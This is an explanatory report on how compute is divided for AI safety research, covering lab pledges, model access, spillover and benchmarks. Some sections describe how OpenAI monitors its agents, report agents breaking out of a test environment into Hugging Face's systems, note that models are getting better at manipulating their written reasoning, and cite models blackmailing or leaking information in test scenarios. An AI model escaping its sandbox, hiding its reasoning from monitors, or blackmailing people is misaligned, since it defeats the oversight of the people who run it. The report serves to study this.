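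Companies have reasons to keep their models closed. A stolen copy could help competitors, and criminals could strip out its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to give auditors deeper access without handing over the parameters. Auditors could work on the company's premises, sign legal agreements, or use an API that returns activations and other internal measurements. These arrangements require little compute, but they need the company's consent, which a funder can't get by paying for more chips.

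### Inspecting a model on someone else's chips

Open weights are of limited use to someone who can't run the model. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes eleven 80-gigabyte chips, nearly three times as many as a typical academic has.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research facility led from Northeastern University with NSF funding, runs such models for other people. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *NNsight and NDIF*. An experiment has four steps:

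1. The researcher writes a short program on their own computer using NNsight, a free software library. The program specifies which activations to read or change.
2. NNsight turns these instructions into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF feeds the prompt through its copy of the model and carries out the operations at the chosen layers.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

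For example, a researcher may want to know where a model represents "Texas" when it names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They can record the activations from a similar prompt about a city in California, then insert them at one layer while the model processes the Dallas prompt. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, that layer probably holds information about the state. Repeating this for every layer takes about a hundred short runs, and the researcher does not need to download the model.

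Sharing also saves compute. An interpretability researcher may need a large model for only a few seconds between long periods of reading and programming. If each of 50 groups hosted its own copy, they would need 550 chips, most of them idle most of the time. With NDIF, many people can use the same copy, because one person's changes to the activations don't affect anyone else's experiment.

NDIF works with open-weight models, so it solves the problem of hosting a model but not of getting permission to study one. An AI company could offer outsiders a similar service for a closed model. The company would probably want to limit how much data they could take away, since large numbers of activations might help someone copy the model.

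### Should funders pay for chips or for access to models?

Before NAIRR existed, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane (2022) argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that it should provide access to large trained models as well as compute. They expected research to depend increasingly on these models, and companies to become less willing to let people download them. Academics with more compute would then still be unable to study the most important systems. They proposed that NAIRR host models from companies, universities and government agencies, and let researchers spend their compute budgets on using them through an API. Outsiders could look for security flaws and biases, while the API would make the models harder to misuse.

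For experiments on finished models, using an existing model costs far less than training one. Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example costs about $2.8 million. A study that runs 100 million tokens through it needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 14 H100-hours, which cost $47. Chips often run well below their training speed when a model is generating text, so the real cost might be $500. Even then, the money needed to train one such model would pay for more than 5,000 studies of an existing one.

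This doesn't help with questions about training itself, such as the effects of filtering or poisoning the data. No company is likely to have a suitable set of models already, and access to a frontier model wouldn't reveal how different training data would have changed it.

But only one team has to do the training. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so others can now try to break the filtered ones with about two chips each. Pythia's training data and many intermediate versions are also public, so people can study how a model changes as it learns. A funder could pay for one well-designed series of models and make it public, rather than giving a hundred teams too few chips to train anything similar. The designers would have to decide in advance what to vary, though, and a researcher with a different question would need a new series.

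Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that public compute go to research that companies may neglect, including interpretability, safety and the scrutiny of large models. For a funder with a limited budget, that would mean hosting large open-weight models for everyone, paying for a few shared training series, and reserving some chips for experiments that neither would support. Researchers would still need agreements with developers to test closed frontier models.

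## How much compute do AI companies give to safety?

The companies that own the frontier models decide for themselves how much compute their safety teams get. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had at the time to research on controlling future systems, but people familiar with the team responsible say it received much less. In 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week. These are percentages of different totals, so comparing them reveals little about which company gives more.

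### How companies divide their compute

Inside a company, safety research competes for chips with customers, the training of new models and capability experiments. In a filing before it sold shares to the public in 2026, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also said in the filing, which Gan (2026) quotes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that demand for compute had usually exceeded what it had. If so, any chip a safety team gets is one that somebody else in the company wanted. The pool isn't perfectly flexible, though. Anthropic warned that if its needs changed, it could be left with leased or dedicated equipment that suited them poorly.

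Gan reports that at least 73% of the compute spending in one frontier developer's accounts for 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The difference doesn't prove that this developer favours research more than OpenAI does, because the first figure measures spending and the second measures computing, and the compute not used for paying customers could include use by free users and the company's own staff.

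Staff now use a lot of compute just by working with AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes internal measurements that OpenAI published in September 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher there was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000.

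Much less is public about how companies split research compute between final training runs and experiments, which made Whitfill and Wu's estimates less reliable.

### The terms of OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made its promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it with vast amounts of compute.

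In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. The total was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would not grow as the company bought more chips.

It was also unclear how quickly OpenAI would provide the compute. According to a source in Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the last year.

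As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and its total then tripled every year, a little slower than the world's supply grew from 2022.

| Year of the pledge | All chips | Safety chips at 20% a year | Share of all chips | Safety chips at 5% a year | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 5,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 300,000 | 20,000 | 6.7% | 5,000 | 1.7% |
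| 3 | 900,000 | 20,000 | 2.2% | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700,000 | 20,000 | 0.7% | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Safety would get four times as much compute under the first version as under the second. But even under the first, OpenAI would have kept its promise while giving safety less than 1% of its chips in the final year.

### Did OpenAI keep the pledge?

OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year into the planned four years, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn then spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023.

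According to these sources, the team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. The team still published experiments in December 2023 on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that Anthropic later gave to its Claude agents. One source said the compute shortage had held back more ambitious ideas.

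Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the only person with enough influence to win it chips. Another source told Kahn the trouble had started earlier. In either case, the published promise did little to protect the team's share when managers divided up the chips each quarter.

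The New Yorker reported more specifically in 2026 that the team's share was 1% to 2%. If that is right, the team was well below both of the even rates in the table during its only year. That share could still fit the version in which most of the compute comes in the fourth year, but a company that intended to give the team compute later probably would not have disbanded it.

OpenAI's defence is that it meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it said it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to this company-wide work over several years, and that it was still honouring the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this account. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute.

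However, the letter also changed what the pledge covers. In 2023, OpenAI pledged the compute to "superintelligence alignment", which it described as additional to its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. If all safety work counts, the company can meet the target with projects it would have needed anyway to sell its products.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but they agreed on the main point, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The Superalignment team therefore very likely got far less compute than readers of the announcement would have expected. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has broken the literal terms. The four years run until July 2027, and checking would require knowing how much compute the company had secured at the start and how much every relevant team has used since.

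### The shares reported in 2026

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research done by AI systems used about 12% in the same week. The two categories may overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes.

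This is more useful than the 2023 pledge in one way, because it describes compute the company had already used and gives the total and the dates. But one week may not be typical. If a large training run had started on July 14, safety's share would have dropped even if the safety team had kept every chip. If a project that used 2% of research compute could reasonably count as either safety or capability, reclassifying it would also change the share, from 6% to 4% or 8%. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together.

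MIT Technology Review reported in September that, according to Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, the company had moved 5% to 10% of its compute towards safety. This figure is the increase in safety's share, so the total depends on how much safety had before. If safety previously had 2% of the compute, it would now have 7% to 12%, but if it had 10%, it would now have 15% to 20%.

Some researchers want a much larger share than any of these. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. These budgets also pay for salaries, so a company could meet that target while giving safety much less than a third of its chips, particularly if it hired many theorists.

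### One allocation, four percentages

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 chips. It uses half to serve customers and half for research and development, including 100,000 for the final training run of its next model. Safety researchers have 30,000. Three years ago, the company had 40,000 chips in total.

| What the company counts | Total chips | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| All its chips | 1,000,000 | 3% |
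| All research and development | 500,000 | 6% |
| Research without the final training run | 400,000 | 7.5% |
| The chips it had three years ago | 40,000 | 75% |

Every percentage is correct. The last is a share of the kind of total OpenAI used in its pledge, and it is 25 times the first, although both describe the same 30,000 chips.

Real companies also differ in how much compute they have. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic had considerably less but probably over 1 million. If Anthropic had 1 million and used 50% to 73% of them for research and development, 6% of that share would be 30,000 to 44,000 H100-equivalents. For OpenAI, 5% to 10% of all its compute would be 85,000 to 170,000, or about 43,000 to 85,000 if Chen meant only research compute and that was half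 the total.

So the compute that OpenAI moved could be about as much as Anthropic's safety research used in total, or more than five times as much. Both companies had probably added chips by the summer of 2026, so the real amounts are probably larger and the comparison is even less certain.

A safety team with 6% of a big developer's research compute can still do experiments that no university could afford. With 30,000 H100s, a safety team could train all 72 models in the data-poisoning study in about six hours. Nvidia's pledge to UK researchers would pay for about 1,700 H100s.

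### The compute cost of monitoring

Companies also use compute to watch over the models they are running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then greatly expanded its monitoring, which it describes in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The system works in stages:

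1. Small detectors check the model's activations each time it produces a token.
2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. They look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious ones, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
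4. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Checking every token with the largest investigator would take a great deal of compute, so the low-compute detectors determine where most of the compute is used. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, with large differences between types of work.

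Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, not to the company's total compute. OpenAI requires monitoring when it trains or tests its stronger models with tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code. The training rule covers reinforcement learning. Suppose a run uses 6,000 chips to generate the model's attempts at a task and 4,000 to update the model. Only generating the attempts is inference, so monitoring would need about 1,200 more chips, adding 12% to the run's compute.

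The share of a company's total compute that monitoring uses depends on how much inference the company monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much it monitors. In the example company with 1,000,000 chips, monitoring 100,000 chips' worth of inference would take 20,000 chips, or 2% of the total. Monitoring three times as much would take 6%.

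Adding these chips to the ones for safety research would be misleading. A good experiment can teach researchers something they can use on later models, whereas a company needs chips for monitoring every time it runs a model. If OpenAI doubled its training with agents, it would need about twice as many monitoring chips because it was doing more risky work, not because it had become more cautious. In the example, counting 20,000 monitoring chips as safety research would raise the reported share from 6% of research and development to 10%, with no additional research.

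More compute may not make monitoring reliable, either. The system depends partly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this method is becoming less trustworthy because models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Extra investigators can't read reasoning the model never wrote, although the detectors that check activations might still find signs of it.

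Safeguards also use chip time that nobody counts as safety compute. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped many research jobs until it could isolate them from the internet and from each other. In August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company was moving safety and alignment work first. That order could help safety researchers even if their share of the chips stayed the same, because they could start using the new systems while other teams waited.

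### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that a new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, and required stricter security for any work on it. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, The Next Web reports.

These percentages are enough to work out how the chips were divided. If A is Astra's original allocation and B is that of the other models, then:

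0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

This makes B about 2.9 times A. For every 100 chips in the workloads that OpenAI analysed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The restriction clearly reduced work on the model that worried OpenAI, but total compute use fell by only about 2% because most of the chips were running other work within a week. OpenAI interprets this to mean that compute stays valuable under new controls, so it moves to other uses. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August despite the restrictions.

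The 15% figure doesn't measure how far the restriction achieved its purpose, which was to make work on Astra more secure. Chips that train a weaker model don't carry the same risk. Their new uses may also have done less to advance the company's best models. If so, the restriction slowed capability research by more than the total suggests.

The figures also don't show that the compute went to capability research, because they are broken down by model rather than by purpose. Some of the increase could have been safety experiments on older models. Some might have happened anyway, because OpenAI had been restarting jobs it had stopped in July. A single week is also too short to tell whether the shift lasted. Still, the episode is a reason not to assume that chips freed by slowing one project will sit idle or go to safety teams.

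### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic made a larger change on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive called for laws to slow frontier development and described steps Anthropic had already taken. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, from November to January. An Associated Press report on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, says the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

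According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic is using the pause to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computer systems that better protect its models from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. These commitments of time and people are hard to convert into a share of compute. More staff on safety will probably use more chips, but how many depends on the kind of work they do.

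Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates a much smaller effect on the technology itself. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours a much longer slowdown. The group's model predicts that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI was speeding up its own development, the model predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

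The two views are compatible, because a company can release a product six weeks late but lose much less than six weeks of progress if its researchers keep running experiments in the meantime. Lifland points out that Anthropic is not stopping its other research and development.

The chips intended for pretraining could make a big difference to safety research during those weeks. If the run needed 100,000 chips, a six-week delay would free as much compute as a safety team with 30,000 chips uses in 20 weeks. Anthropic could give that compute to the people it has moved to alignment, or use it for customers or for experiments on making the next model more capable. It will need the chips back when pretraining starts.

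## Does safety research also make AI systems more capable?

Capability spillover is a gain in capability that results from safety work. The best-known example is the training method behind ChatGPT, which began as alignment research. People still disagree about whether developing it was a mistake, mostly because they disagree about what would have happened without it.

### Why the order of inventions matters

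The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that could threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce such threats (2019 wording, quoted in *Differential technological development*). Even if nobody can stop a technology forever, people may be able to influence which technologies arrive first.

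Suppose a dangerous kind of AI and a method for controlling it are both expected at the same time in 2030. A research project that brings the method forward by twelve months and the AI by three gives developers nine months to adopt the method before the AI arrives. A project that does the reverse leaves them without the method for the first nine months after the AI arrives, even though it also made the method arrive sooner.

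Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply similar reasoning to individual safety papers. They call a safety method's effect on general capabilities a "capabilities externality" and want researchers to measure it along with the method's effect on safety. They don't regard capability as bad in itself. A smarter model can avoid some accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

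Some researchers argue that they have to advance capability to study the dangers of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of other people are already advancing capability, so safety researchers can wait and use the results.

### How human feedback made language models useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and to train it towards the ones they rated highly. Most researchers he talked to thought human judgments were too expensive for this. He wanted to show that the method was practical, so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising work that humans can't easily judge.

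Christiano and his colleagues first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), they estimated that 5,000 human judgments took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps:

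1. People wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their choices.
3. The language model practised on more prompts and changed to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model in step 2 gives each answer a score r. The usual formula, which *B-Pref* (2021) sets out for sequences of actions, turns two scores into the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

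P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and scores of 2 and 1 give 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were safer in some ways. When a task required them to stick to a given text, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, though they were no less biased.

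The InstructGPT models were also far more useful than the original GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model needs less than a hundredth of the compute to write an answer of the same length.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more training compute the original model would have needed to match this kind of improvement. The estimate was over 3,900 times as much for following instructions and over 130 times as much on some other language tests, though many of those tests showed no gain. The extra training took about 0.31% of the original compute, which would cost about $9,000 for the 100-billion-parameter model priced earlier. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's experiments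 and don't put much confidence in any single figure.

The uneven results suggest that RLHF mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. Some abilities got worse at first, including translating from French and answering questions about a text. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into step 3.

### Was developing RLHF a mistake?

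OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in November 2022. Two months later, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In early 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and commenters argued about the post at length.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research.

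Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and built on a stronger model than the original GPT-3. He thought training it to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and he expected that others would have developed RLHF eventually. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of only 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka replied that the extra money would go towards advanced AI more directly than most investment does, so it might speed it up three to five times as much.

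The evidence on whether imitation would have been enough was poor. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on people's favourite answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference, but others pointed out that OpenAI might have changed more than the training method. Habryka thought a chatbot without RLHF wasn't a viable product, and cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile conversations. However, he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

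A different critic said that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters, which applies to both the benefits and the harm. So the balance depends on what safety researchers gained from having RLHF early. Christiano says they could study real failures of a basic method instead of guessing at them, and that more ambitious proposals for supervising AI use the same ingredients. The curves Gao and colleagues measured for over-optimised reward models are an example of the first benefit.

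The spillover is hard to deny, since a method developed for alignment made a model more useful than one with over a hundred times as many parameters. The claim that it lost the world a lot of time is much weaker, because every estimate in the exchange was a guess and most came to weeks rather than years. If RLHF did more harm than that, it was probably by starting a race between companies, an effect that is difficult to measure in weeks.

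### Interpretability and anomaly detection

Interpretability findings can also help people design better models. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Later that year, a team led from Stanford used a task based on this behavior to test alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models. The alternatives were bad at recalling earlier tokens and comparing them, so the team designed H3, which could do both. A small hybrid of H3 and a transformer predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size. The team might have found the weakness anyway, because their other main test, recalling paired items, did not depend on Anthropic's discovery.

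Anomaly detection research seems to have much less spillover into capabilities. An anomaly detector flags inputs that are unlike a model's training data, so that a person or a backup system can take over. More accurate image models tend to detect anomalies better without any special effort. But Hendrycks and Mazeika, who have both developed such detectors, show that researchers can improve detection a lot without making the model more accurate. Their evidence is from image models in 2022, so it may not apply to language models or agents. Filtering training data may also have little spillover. In more recent work by O'Brien and colleagues, it hardly changed their models' general knowledge.

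### Comparing safety benchmarks with capability

Researchers often judge a safety method by a benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a score. If the score rises whenever models become more capable, a company can train a bigger model and report the result as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for benchmarks with this problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika were on the team. Their method has four steps:

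1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models (its "first principal component"). This is the capability score, and it accounts for about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.
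4. Repeat step 3 with training compute instead of the capability score, for the 21 models whose compute is known or can be estimated.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The scale runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings.

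| Benchmark (a higher score is safer) | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY: understanding long texts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS: recognising moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench: giving answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CrowS-Pairs: avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
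| Human jailbreaks: resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy: not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP biology: lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The capability tests have an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.4 as low and conclude that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. Those benchmarks include two that Hendrycks helped create, ETHICS and a set of difficult photographs called ImageNet-A.

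### What a high correlation means

When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, a better score is weak evidence of work specifically on safety. For example, Google has reported results on part of a bias benchmark called BBQ as a safety measure. The questions in that part can be answered from the text provided, so they largely test reading comprehension, and scores on them have a correlation of 0.77 with capability. BBQ includes them only for comparison with questions where the text doesn't settle the answer, for which the correlation is −0.37.

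The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, adds up two parts, and lower is better:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

An overconfident model can get a better Brier score, meaning a lower one, than a perfectly calibrated model. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always claims to be certain is overconfident but scores 0.05. Across chat models, the Brier score has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone has a correlation of 0.20.

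However, these correlations show how safety scores change as models become more capable, not whether work on safety makes models more capable, which is what spillover means. A method that corrects one model's misconceptions might leave its other abilities unchanged, even though larger models also have fewer misconceptions. To measure spillover, researchers have to test a model's other abilities before and after applying the method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

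Some benchmarks also weren't meant to measure how safe a model is. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was intended to help researchers study how people can supervise models that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between GPQA scores and capability, but this doesn't show whether a supervision method works.

### Can a problem matter if scale improves it?

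A safety property can improve with scale and still need work. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 5% while people use it for ten times as many decisions, the number of errors rises fivefold. Rare failures could also remain after average performance improves. An AI system might keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but pursue the wrong goal, and a test of everyday helpfulness wouldn't reveal that.

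Ren and colleagues accept that such failures might persist, but say that current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. If a benchmark measures the right property and correlates highly with capability, they expect later models to improve on it anyway. They would rather researchers work on problems that will remain or get worse, and they cite Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" as a reason not to work on weaknesses that more compute will fix. They also reject the idea that capability makes AI safer overall, because the models that gave more truthful answers also knew more about weapons.

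Their advice is sensible if there is time to wait for the better model, but less convincing when people already rely on the current one or when the failure could be serious before scaling fixes it.

### Newer results

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to compare nine safety benchmarks that are not closely tied to capability. Most correlated weakly with each other, except three tests of jailbreak resistance. The part of safety that capability doesn't explain is therefore probably many separate properties, and progress on one may not improve the others.

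Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges which were unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores. This second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, which is a reason to be cautious about Ren and colleagues' results from 26 models too.

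Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information (a correlation of −0.44). They ran each model only once per benchmark and treat all their results as exploratory.

### Where large safety experiments help most

These results help a safety team decide how to use a large amount of compute. Suppose current models fail each of two equally serious tests 20% of the time. Without special effort, the next generation will fail the first test 10% of the time but will still fail the second 20%. The team has enough chips to study one problem at full scale, and expects to halve its failure rate.

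| The team studies | Failures on test 1 | Failures on test 2 | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 20% | none |
| Problem 1 | 5% | 20% | 5 points |
| Problem 2 | 10% | 10% | 10 points |

The same compute does twice as much good on the problem that scale doesn't fix, and it probably contributes less to capabilities. If general ability helps a model pass a safety test, one way to improve the score is to make the model more capable, and capability researchers will want to know how. The case for using compute is stronger if a problem gets worse as models grow, as sycophancy and hazardous knowledge did, because the problem may barely appear in small models. Targeted work can help with such problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that fine-tuning for safety made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from general improvements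 in capability.

Finding out which problems scale will fix can take fairly little compute. Ren and colleagues, for example, compared existing models. The answer can change as new models come out, though. The researchers think some older robustness tests, such as ImageNet-A, may have measured something distinct from general ability in earlier models, but that newer models' scores mostly reflect general ability.

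Even a safety method that adds nothing to a model's abilities can speed up capability research indirectly. If a company releases a model that it would have held back without better protection against jailbreaks, it can spend the revenue on chips for the next model.

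## Does cheaper compute make AI safer or more dangerous?

When compute gets cheaper, developers can afford more of it for both capability and safety. Early writers on AI risk mostly expected this to make AI more dangerous. In a mathematical model from 2023, the effect depends on how quickly safety becomes more expensive as AI systems improve, and there is little evidence on that.

### The older argument against faster hardware

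Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, compared one route to AI with natural selection. Evolution produced humans by keeping chance mutations that worked. Researchers could likewise accumulate working algorithms until they have a powerful system, without deeply understanding the whole. He thought the danger was that they would believe the system was friendly anyway. Civil engineers, by contrast, can promise that a bridge will hold 30 tons because they deliberately choose a design they understand.

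In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that faster hardware lets developers build AI with less insight, because they can rely more on trial and error. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he also expects faster hardware to bring AI sooner and to help small projects, which are less likely to be careful, compete with larger ones. It could also leave a larger compute overhang, meaning more compute is available than current systems use. The first powerful system could then improve very quickly, leaving people less time to respond. Bostrom sees one advantage in this, because a single authority would be more likely to end up in charge, but he concludes that faster hardware is probably bad.

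In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks how hardware affects which kind of AI comes first. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip of a given price doubles about every two years. Gwern cites estimates that simulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴³ operations per second. An AI designed from scratch might need far fewer if someone found efficient algorithms. Slower progress in hardware would therefore make designed AI more likely to come first, while simulated brains would be favoured if software progress slowed. Gwern doesn't argue that anyone should slow hardware down, and warns that delaying economic growth would lead to deaths.

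The general point holds up well, although simulated brains did not come first. Cheap hardware favours methods that use a lot of it, such as large language models, and researchers can still explain only small parts of what happens inside these models. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, suspected in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight. If that had been right, cheap chips would have mattered much less.

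### Cheap hardware also helps safety researchers

Bostrom accepted that computers had helped people who worried about AI, because the internet let them find each other and develop their ideas. But he thought existing hardware was good enough for that. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, replied that people could have said the same about many kinds of past progress and been wrong. She also thought waiting for AI might be riskier than Bostrom assumed, because some other disaster could come first.

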